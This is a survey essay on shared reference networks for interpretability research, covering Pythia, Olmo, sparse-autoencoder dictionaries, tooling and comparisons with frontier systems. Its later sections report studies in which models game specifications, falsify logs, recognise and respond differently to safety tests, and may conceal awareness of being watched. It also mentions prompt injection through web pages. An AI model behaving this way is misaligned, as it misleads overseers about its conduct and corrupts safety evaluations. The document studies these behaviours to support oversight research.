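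They tested the relationship more directly by training a sparse network together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of a particular dense network. When they changed the sparse network's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark and translated the change, the dense network became much more likely to produce a single mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect. Both experiments used four-layer networks and hand-picked features.

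Sheng and Fu's results are less favourable. They trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to predict the next step in short formal proofs, then compared the circuits. The dense version and one with 75% of its weights at zero shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. The two seemed to share many of their most important attention heads, but only because the selection rule broke ties between equally ranked heads the same way each time. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. These results make it risky to assume that a circuit diagram from a sparse network also describes a dense one. However, they don't prove that sparsity changed how the network solved the task, because two dense networks might also share few connections.

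Networks that are easier to understand may be more useful for testing interpretability methods. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small network on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only 8 can be active at once. Most neurons have a recognizable meaning, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story, so Korznikov and colleagues could check whether interpretability tools recovered the real neurons.

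Sparse autoencoders scored lower than transcoders, which learn to imitate what a layer computes instead of just reconstructing its output. The averages were 0.465 and 0.709, where 1 is a perfect match. But this ranking applies to an ordinary network only if that network also computes with a few active features at a time. Both tools depend on that assumption, and it can't be tested on a network built to satisfy it.

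Another option is to simplify an existing network instead of training a legible one. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposed this as one way around the inefficiency of sparse training. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a dense matrix of weights with the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. It does this for all 48 main weight matrices in GPT-2 small, but for only one at a time in Qwen3.5-27B. The result is an approximation, but of the network that researchers wanted to understand.

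Ordinary networks may also need less simplification than researchers thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as sparse as those made of autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject.

### Looking where the light is best

Critics compare this kind of research to a man who loses his keys in a dark street but searches under a lamp post because he can see there. The choice of tasks partly supports this criticism. Wang and colleagues studied a sentence with a one-word answer, and Gao and colleagues chose three tasks to interpret by hand because the tasks seemed simple. Gao and colleagues accept that a frontier system may do many things that have no simple description. If researchers report mainly the behaviours they managed to explain, the field will seem closer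 to understanding frontier systems than it is.

The best argument for studying tractable networks is that some discoveries made in them also apply to larger ones. In 2021 Anthropic researchers found induction heads in toy transformers with two layers and no neurons. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. Researchers later found them in much larger networks, and some of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit are induction heads. Researchers also learned useful ways of thinking about transformers from toy models, though some techniques that work well on toy models work badly on larger networks.

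If a method can't explain a network with 432 parameters, its users should be cautious about applying it to one with a trillion. ARC goes further and calls full understanding of its tiny networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large language models, since language models can easily do the same tasks. That is plausible but not certain, because ARC's own results on wide random networks suggest that some kinds of regularity appear only in large networks.

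None of these replies helps if the small network doesn't show the behaviour being studied. Researchers can study copying in a two-layer network and indirect objects in GPT-2 small, but they can study refusal only in a network that can recognize a dangerous request. GPT-2 small was never trained to refuse requests, as assistants are, so it would be a poor choice for that work however little compute it needs.

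## Which shared resources make a network a common reference?

OpenAI published the final weights of GPT-2 small, but not its training text or any checkpoints from earlier in training. Researchers could work out how the network predicts "Anna" rather than "Tom", but not when the circuit responsible formed, whether another training run would have produced it, or which texts led to it. Answering those questions requires material from the developer or enough money to train a new network. Several developers have since published such material. They and others have also released feature dictionaries, software and websites, which help people study networks in roughly the way that stock centres and databases help people study fruit flies.

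### Checkpoints and siblings

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, designed the Pythia language models for scientific work. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released 16 models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size comes in two versions, one trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on the same collection with near-duplicates removed.

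Each network has 154 checkpoints. Eleven cover the first 512 steps of training, and the rest follow every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. None of the older suites that Biderman and colleagues compared had more than 30 checkpoints at every size.

Checkpoints show when a mechanism forms. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) searched for circuits at every Pythia checkpoint. Induction heads and several other known circuits appeared after roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens, in the first 4% of training. If EleutherAI had saved a checkpoint only every 20 billion tokens, the first one after the untrained network would already have had all these circuits, and researchers could not have told which formed first.

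All the Pythia networks in a version also trained on the same text in the same order, and EleutherAI provides a tool that reproduces the exact text behind each step. Researchers can therefore take any checkpoint and know which passages the network had already trained on. Without that record, they could not ask whether a network is more likely to memorize a passage from late in training than one from early on. (Biderman and colleagues found that the position made no difference.)

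The original Pythia suite has only one run for each size and version, so a researcher who finds a circuit in it can't tell whether the circuit is an accident of that run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with about 7,000 new checkpoints. Each new run has its own seed, which changes both the starting weights and how the text is divided into batches.

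Sibling networks of the same size got similar scores on most tests. But they agreed only moderately on individual questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, with sudden jumps in their training error. Someone who had only one of those two runs could not have known it was unusual.

Fewer extra seeds are available for larger networks. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because they could not afford larger runs. They mention another group that trained ten 7-billion-parameter networks from different seeds but had not published the checkpoints.

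### Open training data

The most direct way to test whether certain texts gave a network some behaviour is to change the texts and train it again. To study gender bias, Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% or 21% of Pythia's training (about 21 or 63 billion tokens) after changing most of the pronouns to feminine ones. The retrained networks scored lower on a measure of bias. With only the finished weights, they could have measured the bias but not tested whether the pronouns contributed to it.

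The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) offers much more data, and for larger networks. It released *Olmo 3* in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 20 November 2025, and an update called Olmo 3.1 three weeks later. The main training mix contains about 6 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as Pythia's. Ai2 also published the larger pool it drew the mix from, the training code and logs, all the intermediate checkpoints, and a sample of 150 billion tokens for people with less computing power.

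Unlike Pythia, Olmo 3 also has a published record of how a text predictor became an assistant. Ai2 trained one branch, Think, to reason at length before answering and another, Instruct, to answer directly. Both went through three stages: imitating example answers, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Ai2 released the network after each stage, so researchers can investigate which stage introduced a behaviour such as refusing a request. *Represented but misread* (2026) included two generations of Olmo for this reason, along with Apertus, a Swiss network.

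In a third branch, RL-Zero, Ai2 applied reinforcement learning directly to the text predictor. *Olmo 3* explains why this needs open data. If a network's earlier training text included the test questions, even meaningless rewards can seem to improve its reasoning. Ai2 could search the text for overlaps and remove the affected problems from the reinforcement learning. Researchers who use a network with secret training data can't rule out that an apparent improvement comes from such overlaps.

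Open data also lets people search for the origin of an output. OLMoTrace, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* covers in its review of data attribution, looks for long stretches of a network's output that also occur word for word in its training text. This is a good way to spot copying, but a match doesn't show that the passage caused the output. The network may have learned a common phrase from thousands of other texts, so a causal claim requires retraining the network or estimating what retraining would do.

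Researchers can now choose networks other than Olmo. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an October release under Apache 2.0 with all its training data and a checkpoint for each stage of assistant training, though users must accept a usage policy before downloading the networks. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes similar material for a mixture-of-experts network, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (2.8 billion of 16 billion). Researchers can use the network's checkpoints to study how different groups of parameters come to specialize.

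### Feature dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder's set of features is often called a dictionary. Researchers with enough computing power can train their own, so the main advantage of a shared dictionary is that everyone uses the same features. Two dictionaries for the same network can differ just because they were trained from different random seeds. If two groups train their own and both report a "refusal feature", readers can't tell from the papers whether they found the same thing. With a common dictionary, "layer 53, feature 50705" refers to exactly one direction in the network, much as "neuron 447" did in InceptionV1.

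Google's Gemma networks have the most extensive set of shared resources. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 at five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Some layers also have dictionaries with up to a million features. The CC-BY-4.0 licence lets anyone reuse all of these resources with credit. The work required storing about 110 petabytes of data, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). That is around 60,000 times the space needed for GPT-2 small's activations on 100 million tokens, and few universities could have done this work.

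McDougall and colleagues made the dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by further training the ones for the base versions, which had not yet been trained as assistants. Researchers can therefore compare a feature before and after that training. But Google has not published Gemma 3's training text or intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can't find out when the feature formed or which texts produced it.

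Other networks now have dictionaries. In May, the Qwen team at Alibaba released *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which provides them for seven networks, including two mixtures of experts. In one example, a Qwen3 network mixed Chinese into an English answer. The team found that a feature for Chinese text, number 6159, was strongly active, and suppressing it removed the Chinese.

Most of the Qwen-Scope dictionaries are for base networks, which limits their use for studying assistants. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another set, trained on the chat versions of three Qwen3 networks and used to make those networks refuse requests. In June, the researchers promised to release the weights in the following months. The paper also compares the earlier collections, including Llama Scope, which covers Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

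| Collection | Networks | Versions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B and 27B | Base, and some for the 9B chat version | Every layer and sublayer of 2B and 9B, some layers of 27B |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | Base | Every layer and sublayer |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Base and chat | Every layer and sublayer, plus transcoders |
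| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 networks, 1.7B to 35B | Base, except for one chat version | The output of every layer |

These collections are harder to compare than they appear in the table. Some tokens, often the first in a text, produce activations so large that they can dominate any average. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the Gemma and Llama collections leave out tokens that mark the start or end of a text, while Qwen-Scope filters out very large activations without giving the exact threshold. One dictionary may therefore score better than another partly because its makers left out different tokens.

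All the dictionaries are also approximations. In the same tests, a Gemma Scope dictionary for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B left about 23% of the variation in the activations unexplained when it used 38 features per token, and 19% when it used 76. If a behaviour depends on the unexplained part, researchers won't find its cause in the dictionary.

### Software, websites and borrowed hardware

Much of the everyday work depends on shared software. TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom introduced in 2022, lets researchers read or change a network's activations at built-in points. It gives corresponding parts the same names in different networks, so researchers can often move an experiment from GPT-2 small to Pythia by changing little more than the network's name. The SAELens library loads dictionaries in a similar way, and Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page gives the few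 lines of code needed.

Neuronpedia is a website where people can look at features without writing code. They can see which texts activate a feature, change its strength and watch how the network's answers change, or trace a circuit. Google hosted the public demonstration of Gemma Scope 2 there. As with OpenAI's Microscope, a reader can follow a link from a paper and check a feature in seconds.

Most groups can't run large networks. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues point out in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) that a network with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory on the processors that run it. They built a library, NNsight, and a shared service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large open-weight networks loaded for many users at once.

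A researcher uses NNsight to specify which activations to read or change. The library turns this into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF, which inserts the operations into the network's computation and returns only the requested values. The same code can run a small network on a laptop, so a group without a cluster can test whether a circuit from a small network also exists in one with hundreds of billions of parameters. NDIF doesn't help with closed systems, although a company could in principle offer the same kind of access to its own.

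Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also surveyed 184 interpretability papers, recording the largest open-weight network in each and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used only networks that scored below 40%, even after much better ones were available. The researchers suspected this was partly because large networks are hard to run. The surveyed papers came from a 2024 review, so the figure predates the Gemma 3 and Qwen dictionaries and may not describe the field today.

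### Who keeps the resources working?

A stored network needs much less care than laboratory flies. Flies have to be moved to fresh food every two weeks, while the Pythia files from 2023 will give the same results as long as somebody hosts them and software can still open them. Most of the work is in making new material for new networks, because a dictionary fits only one layer of one network. When Google replaced Gemma 2 with Gemma 3, it had to train the dictionaries again.

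Google still offers the original Gemma Scope, so researchers can still reproduce earlier papers, but new work tends to follow the new release. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* said that ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, would switch its exercises to the new dictionaries. It also said that the team had given basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority but still hoped others would find the dictionaries useful.

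People outside Google have done some of this work for Gemma 4. Neuronpedia hosts a dictionary by David Chanin, an individual researcher, for one layer of the 31-billion-parameter version. Visitors to his *Gemma 4 SAEs* page can browse the features, but to run their own text through the network, they have to ask the Neuronpedia team.

Fully open networks depend on a small number of organisations, and one of them, Ai2, lost several leaders in 2026. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported that Farhadi was joining Microsoft with Hanna Hajishirzi and others. Both co-wrote the Olmo 3 paper. Ai2 has kept releasing open networks since then, but the departures show how quickly a company can hire away the people a shared resource depends on.

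### Is it still the same network?

A name is not enough to identify a network. EleutherAI retrained the whole Pythia suite in 2023 to fix inconsistencies, and kept the old networks under a slightly different name. Developers can also replace files in an online repository without changing its address. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) therefore gives each network's hash, a code that identifies the exact version of its files, so that anyone who repeats the study can check that they have the same files.

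Another problem is that people often share quantised copies of large networks, which store each weight with fewer bits so that they fit on cheaper hardware. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values before scaling, so nearly every weight changes a little. The copy may give almost the same answers as the original, but its activations will differ slightly in every layer.

Quantising a model can slightly change its activations. This is a problem for dictionaries like those in Gemma Scope, where a feature counts as active only above a certain threshold, because a small change can turn a borderline feature on or off. Researchers who use a quantised copy should first check that the dictionary still reconstructs the copy's activations well, and should repeat their main result on the original model if they can.

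A person who uploads a copy may also have trained it further or changed how it formats conversations. TransformerLens, a standard tool, has traditionally merged some weights when it loads a network, which leaves the predictions the same but changes some activations. Two groups can therefore start from identical files and get different values for the same activation.

### Accumulated results or an ageing network?

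Each result on Pythia makes it more useful for the next experiment, which gives researchers more reason to keep using it. But Pythia's largest network scores around chance on MMLU and can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, as Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* points out. Researchers therefore can't use it to study how a network reasons through a difficult problem or keeps track of a long document, however much earlier work they have to build on.

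Researchers seem willing to switch to a newer network when it has the material they need. In 2024, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* used Pythia and left out OLMo because some of OLMo's checkpoints were missing. By February 2026, *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* used OLMo 2 as its main network and Pythia only to check the results. Two months later, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) included Pythia as an example of an earlier generation, and dropped Pythia's smallest networks because they performed too poorly. Three papers are a small sample, but they suggest that researchers had stayed with Pythia more because of missing checkpoints elsewhere than out of habit.

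Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026 to bring Pythia's approach up to date. It includes five networks, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints and open data and code. The networks handle inputs of up to about 64,000 tokens. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on a machine with eight GPUs, or roughly 190 GPU-hours. Many university groups could therefore repeat it with one thing changed. The largest takes a week on sixteen such machines, or about 21,500 GPU-hours.

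The move has a drawback, however, because only a fifth of Olmicro's layers use ordinary attention. The rest are recurrent, which means they carry forward a compressed summary of the text instead of accessing every earlier token. Much of what researchers learned about Pythia concerns attention heads, and most of Olmicro's layers have no exact counterpart to them. Researchers will have to redo the work of explaining how a network copies a name or continues a repeated phrase for Olmicro.

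When an old and a new network both show a behaviour, it makes sense to study it first in the old one, where more is known, and then repeat the main experiment on the new one. Comparing the two also shows which earlier results are still safe to build on. If the behaviour requires an ability that Pythia lacks, the years of work on Pythia are not a good reason to keep using it.

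## In what respects must a reference network resemble frontier systems?

A reference network needs to resemble a frontier system in whatever affects the behaviour under study, and can differ in everything else. Pythia is a reasonable choice for studying how transformers continue a repeated phrase, because even small transformers learn to do that. It would be a poor choice for studying whether an assistant behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. EleutherAI did not train Pythia as an assistant, and its training data, the Pile, dates from 2020, when people had written very little about safety tests for chatbots.

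Companies that build closed systems publish test results and safety reports, but usually not the number of parameters, the layout of the layers or a list of the training data. Outsiders therefore tend to guess at these from open-weight networks that get similar scores. The guesses may be good, but networks with different designs can get the same score.

### Size, attention and experts

Open-weight networks are probably no longer much smaller than closed ones. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, over 20,000 times as many as GPT-2 small (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). But a network's abilities usually matter more than its size. If a network can't write the code for a cyberattack, its failure to launch one is not evidence of restraint.

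Attention designs have changed, even though the models are still called transformers. In standard multi-head attention, every head computes three short lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value, at each position in the text. The head compares the query *q* at the current position with the key *k* at each position so far, and gives that position the weight softmax(*q*·*k*/√*d*), where *d* is the length of the lists and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Its output is the weighted average of the values.

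Storing the keys and values for a long text takes a lot of memory. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several heads share one set of keys and values, while each head keeps its own queries. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, each layer has 12 query heads but 2 key-value heads, so six query heads share each key-value head, and the keys and values take up a sixth of the space they would if every query head had its own.

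Many recent open-weight networks go further in modifying attention. The Korean network in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) stores keys and values in compressed form, and the one in *Motif 3* (2026) follows each layer of full attention with three layers that attend only to nearby text. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text much as Olmicro's recurrent layers do. The other 24 layers, about a quarter of the total, can attend to all the preceding text, and that share is typical of this year's hybrid networks. In this respect, Olmicro resembles these hybrids more than Pythia does.

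The difference matters if an agent reads a web page containing a hidden malicious instruction and researchers want to know whether that instruction caused the agent's next action. With ordinary attention, they can at least see how much weight each head gave the instruction. A linear attention layer has already blended the instruction into its summary, so methods that work on Pythia may not work on that layer.

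Google has described Gemini 2.5 as a mixture of experts, but the developers of many closed systems haven't said whether they use this design. Most of the largest open-weight networks do. *FORGE* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 typically use 8 of 256 experts per layer for each token, and Qwen3-Coder-Next uses 10 of 512. In the five networks it covers, the expert layers make up 94–98% of the total size. A dense reference network isn't divided into experts, so it can't show whether a safety test would miss a behaviour that depends on rarely used ones.

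Routing between experts also complicates experiments. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that changing an activation in one layer can change which experts later layers select. If the output changes, researchers can't easily tell how much of the effect comes from the activation itself and how much from the change in experts.

### Does attention design matter more than size?

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that a network's attention design affects how hard it is to interpret more than its size does. If so, GPT-2 and Pythia, the field's favourite small networks, could make interpretation look harder than it is, because they use multi-head attention and many newer networks don't.

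Venkatesh compared three Pythia networks with three Qwen2.5 networks, which use grouped-query attention, on three tasks: the indirect-object task, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens (which requires induction heads), and completing facts such as "The capital of France is". For each task, Venkatesh removed heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage.

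| Network | Indirect object | Induction | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | No working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

At about 1.5 billion parameters, breaking induction took 22 removals in Pythia and 6 in Qwen. Breaking recall of shared facts, meaning those that all three networks in a family know, took 50 in Pythia and 1 in Qwen. Even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen took fewer removals to break than the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. The most important heads for recalling facts also stayed the same in Qwen when Venkatesh used a different set of facts, but changed in the larger Pythias. Venkatesh concludes that large deployed systems may be easier to analyse than researchers expect, since most already use grouped-query attention or something similar.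 The paper gives no source for the claim that most use it.

The counts are not quite comparable. Venkatesh removed heads by zeroing their values, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B six query heads share each value. Six removals could therefore affect 36 of its 336 query heads, or 11%, while 22 removals in Pythia-1.4B affect 22 of 384, or 6%. By this count, Pythia's induction circuit is more concentrated than Qwen's. The gap on facts remains after this correction, but the two families were tested on different facts in different formats.

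The results for the most important heads are also suspect. In the two larger Qwens, a single first-layer head dominated both the indirect-object task and factual recall. Every later layer builds on the first, so removing a first-layer head may damage the whole network and not just one circuit. Venkatesh removed some heads elsewhere without causing damage, but that only shows that the first layer is special. The study lacks a test of whether the network could still do unrelated things, such as predict ordinary text, after losing the first-layer head.

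After the removal, the two smaller Qwens preferred the wrong name. That name occurs twice in the sentence, and a badly damaged network might repeat the more frequent name, so the preference doesn't establish that the two networks still worked in other respects.

Size mattered within the Qwen family too. The most important head for indirect objects was in the last layer of the smallest network and the first layer of the other two, although all three use grouped-query attention. The results for the smallest network are unclear, because the paper gives the number of removals that broke its factual recall as one in the table and eight in the text.

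Pythia and Qwen differ in much more than attention. Alibaba trained Qwen on different text, and far more of it, with a different training recipe and tokenizer. Venkatesh acknowledges this, but considers grouped-query attention the simplest explanation. A better test would be to train small networks on the same text in the same order, changing only the number of key-value heads, and to repeat each version with several seeds. If the networks with shared keys and values still broke after losing a smaller share of their heads, and could still predict unrelated text, attention design would be the likely cause. If both versions behaved alike, the cause would more likely be the data or the recipe.

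*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares dense networks with mixtures of experts that use the same number of parameters per token and train on the same amount of text. The mixtures of experts overfitted more when the text was repeated. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a fully open family of larger networks, including a dense network and a mixture of experts that each have over 30 billion parameters and were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. These two would be useful for a first comparison, but they also differ in attention, width and number of layers, so any difference in their circuits could have several causes.

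### Data and later training

Training data may affect how a system behaves in safety tests, but developers of closed systems usually describe theirs only in broad categories, such as public web pages and licensed text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Deckenbach and colleagues trained models further on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored better on safety benchmarks, even though they never mentioned being in a test. Current systems have probably been trained on many real documents of this kind. To find out whether those documents inflate the systems' safety scores, researchers need a reference network whose training text they can search and change.

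Reinforcement learning can also change how a system responds to tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI examined a stage in the training of o3, a 2025 reasoning model. The stage came before any safety training, aimed only to make o3 more capable, and included no safety tests for it to learn from. From the start of this stage to its end, the share of safety-test answers in which o3's written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

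Outsiders can make similar comparisons when developers release versions from before and after reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested four such pairs for specification gaming, or scoring well in a way that the developers or users did not intend. The rate was 32% to 170% higher in the later version of each pair. On average, it roughly quadrupled in coding tasks but rose by less than 50% in other tasks. A reference network without this training would be a poor guide to whether a frontier system games specifications when it can.

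After safety training, a behaviour may be gone, or the system may have just stopped talking about it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared o3 at the end of the earlier stage with the released version. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, reasoning about oversight or rewards outside the scenario fell from 54.9% of answers to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test that gives the model a reason to underperform, both rose. They could not yet tell whether o3 had become honest about the logs or had learned to keep quiet about being watched. Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon suit this question better than most networks because their developers released checkpoints from each stage, though their safety training may differ considerably from OpenAI's.

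Frontier systems increasingly work as agents, using tools and acting over many steps. Mozilla estimates that open networks become able to complete tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The K2 Team trained its largest network with search engines, simulated users and sandboxes (isolated computers where mistakes do no harm). The network still had trouble with unfamiliar harnesses, the software that connects a network to its tools, and needed further training. Researchers who want to know whether an agent will work around a restriction should therefore match the harness as well as the network, because a single question and answer doesn't include a restriction the agent could work around.

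### How capable must a reference be?

In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, the network has to summarize an article whose file is empty. It can cheat by inventing a summary in the right format, but first it has to navigate a computer with typed commands. The versions from before reinforcement learning often couldn't get that far, which partly explains their low rate of cheating.

For recognizing tests, the answer at first seemed to be size. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) probed 15 networks with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters for a signal that separates tests from real use. They concluded that the signal grows with size, following a power law. But they had excluded the Qwen networks, which did not fit the trend, because of suspicions that those networks had already been trained on some benchmarks.

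*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) added Qwen back and covered more sizes per family. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes' score in Qwen2.5 rose to 0.79 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and then partly recovered. In Gemma 2 it fell steadily, from 0.76 at 2 billion to 0.59 at 27 billion. The best layer for the probe also moved, from near the end of Qwen's 3-billion-parameter network to the first few layers of its largest two. A monitor built on the small network and placed in the corresponding layer of a large one would therefore be in the wrong layer.

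Llama 3.2 1B had the strongest signal, but it did no better than guessing when Manek asked it directly. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues asked 37 open-weight networks to sort conversations into tests and real use (*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, 2026). Networks with 2 billion parameters or fewer scored close to chance. The best network, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.71, while people scored 0.82.

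Other results don't support a clean minimum size just above 2 billion parameters. Making a network ten times larger added only about 0.07 to the score, while training it to follow instructions added up to 0.17. Several good scores fell to chance when Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which real requests could look like test questions, so those networks had mostly been recognizing the format. The networks' ranking also depends on the test. Gemma 2 27B was near the top in this study and near chance in Manek's, where the 2-billion-parameter version answered 77% of the questions correctly.

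Closed systems are somewhat better at detecting evaluations. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that the newest model from each of three companies was that company's best, with scores of 0.83 to 0.89. Four open-weight models scored 0.78 to 0.81, about the same as the companies' older models. This suggests that, for this ability, an open-weight network can stand in for the previous generation of closed systems better than for the current one. The gap is small, though, and the choice of questions alone could change a model's score by up to 0.08.

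Recognizing a test is also different from acting on that recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often a model acted covertly, and another in which such edits had at most small effects on the behaviour of open-weight reasoning models. The studies measured different behaviours, so their results may not reflect a real difference between open and closed systems.

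Some behaviours may appear only in newer systems. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), it was rare for versions of o3 to recognize a test of their preferences and then deliberately choose against the stated grader. GPT-5.5 did this much more often, but only when the user's message contained the information about the grader. Researchers cannot tell from a network's size or average test score whether it behaves this way.

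### What takes the place of common ancestry?

Biologists can expect a mouse and a human to share a basic trait because both inherited it from a common ancestor. Networks from different companies usually start from random weights, so they have no such ancestor.

Nearly all reference networks and frontier systems first learn to predict text. Any resemblance this produces is more like convergent evolution than shared ancestry, just as sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to swim fast. The shared task is a good reason to expect similar ways of handling grammar or repetition, which help with prediction whatever the text. There is much less reason to expect them to refuse requests in similar ways, because companies train that separately. Overlapping web text may also give networks similar knowledge and associations, but outsiders can't measure the overlap with a closed system's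 data.

Developers borrow designs from one another. The K2 Team copied the depth, width and attention-head layout of three of its networks from Qwen3, and based its experts on DeepSeek's. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) places DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 in one main line of development. This borrowing makes it easier to generalize among open-weight networks. For closed systems, the closest available match may be a network from the same company. Google builds Gemma with research and technology from Gemini, for instance, but hasn't published enough to show how alike they are.

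Some networks do inherit weights. By December, people had built more than 170,000 networks from Qwen, according to data from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). A finding that holds in a hundred networks built from the same Qwen release is little better as evidence than a finding in one. But inheritance can also be slight. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a network that took about 2.3% of its starting parameters from its predecessor.

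Networks can also acquire traits by imitating other networks' answers. Before reinforcement learning, Olmo 3's Think version had already learned from answers by DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning network. It showed the smallest increase in specification gaming, 32%, which Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues thought unsurprising given this earlier training. A researcher who used only Olmo would probably underestimate the effect of reinforcement learning on a network that has not yet learned to reason. Some of Olmo's behaviors may also come from networks whose training data is closed, even though its own is open.

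Training a reference network on a frontier system's answers can make the two more alike. But the network may learn the style of the answers without the computation that produced them, so similar behavior is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems.

### How quickly does a resemblance fade?

Kimi K3.1 Pro had a 93-day lag in Raschka's comparison, up from 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The network had not changed in that time. As of 3 December, it scored 337, and the best closed model scored 368. No open-weight network scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so choosing a different one would not have avoided the growing lag.

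Designs change less often, but the changes can be large. Kimi K2, from 2025, had about 1 trillion parameters and used attention that covered all the preceding text. A year later, its successor had nearly three times as many parameters and used linear attention in three-quarters of its layers. A circuit diagram of Kimi K2's attention heads could have become a poor guide to Moonshot's next network before other groups finished checking it. The objective of predicting text has barely changed since GPT-2, which may be why induction heads have remained relevant.

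Evidence of resemblance also goes out of date. Li and colleagues published their comparison in September, and the newest models in it were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three had successors by December. Anyone who claims that a network resembles "the frontier" should therefore name the systems and the behaviour compared. A network from 2023 may still be good enough for studying how models copy repeated text. But researchers studying how models recognize tests need to repeat the comparison with each new generation, and they may have to change networks before they have explained the behaviour in the old one.

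## How well do findings carry from one network to another?

Researchers have reason to expect two networks to work alike if they share a training task or design, but they have to compare the networks to find out. Most comparisons so far have used small open-weight networks and simple tasks, and very few have included a frontier system. Broad accounts of how a network performs a task have carried over fairly well, but details such as which attention head performs a given step, or in which layer, usually haven't.

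### What counts as the same mechanism?

Suppose head 6 in layer 4 of one network copies names, and researchers want to know whether a second network has the same head. Looking at head 6 in layer 4 of the second network won't tell them, because the heads in a layer have no natural order and training can give the job to any of them. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, takes an idea from neuroscience, where researchers match cell types across animals by what the cells do, when they are active and what they connect to. Trott suggests five ways in which parts of two networks can correspond:

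- Functional: they do the same job, wherever they are.
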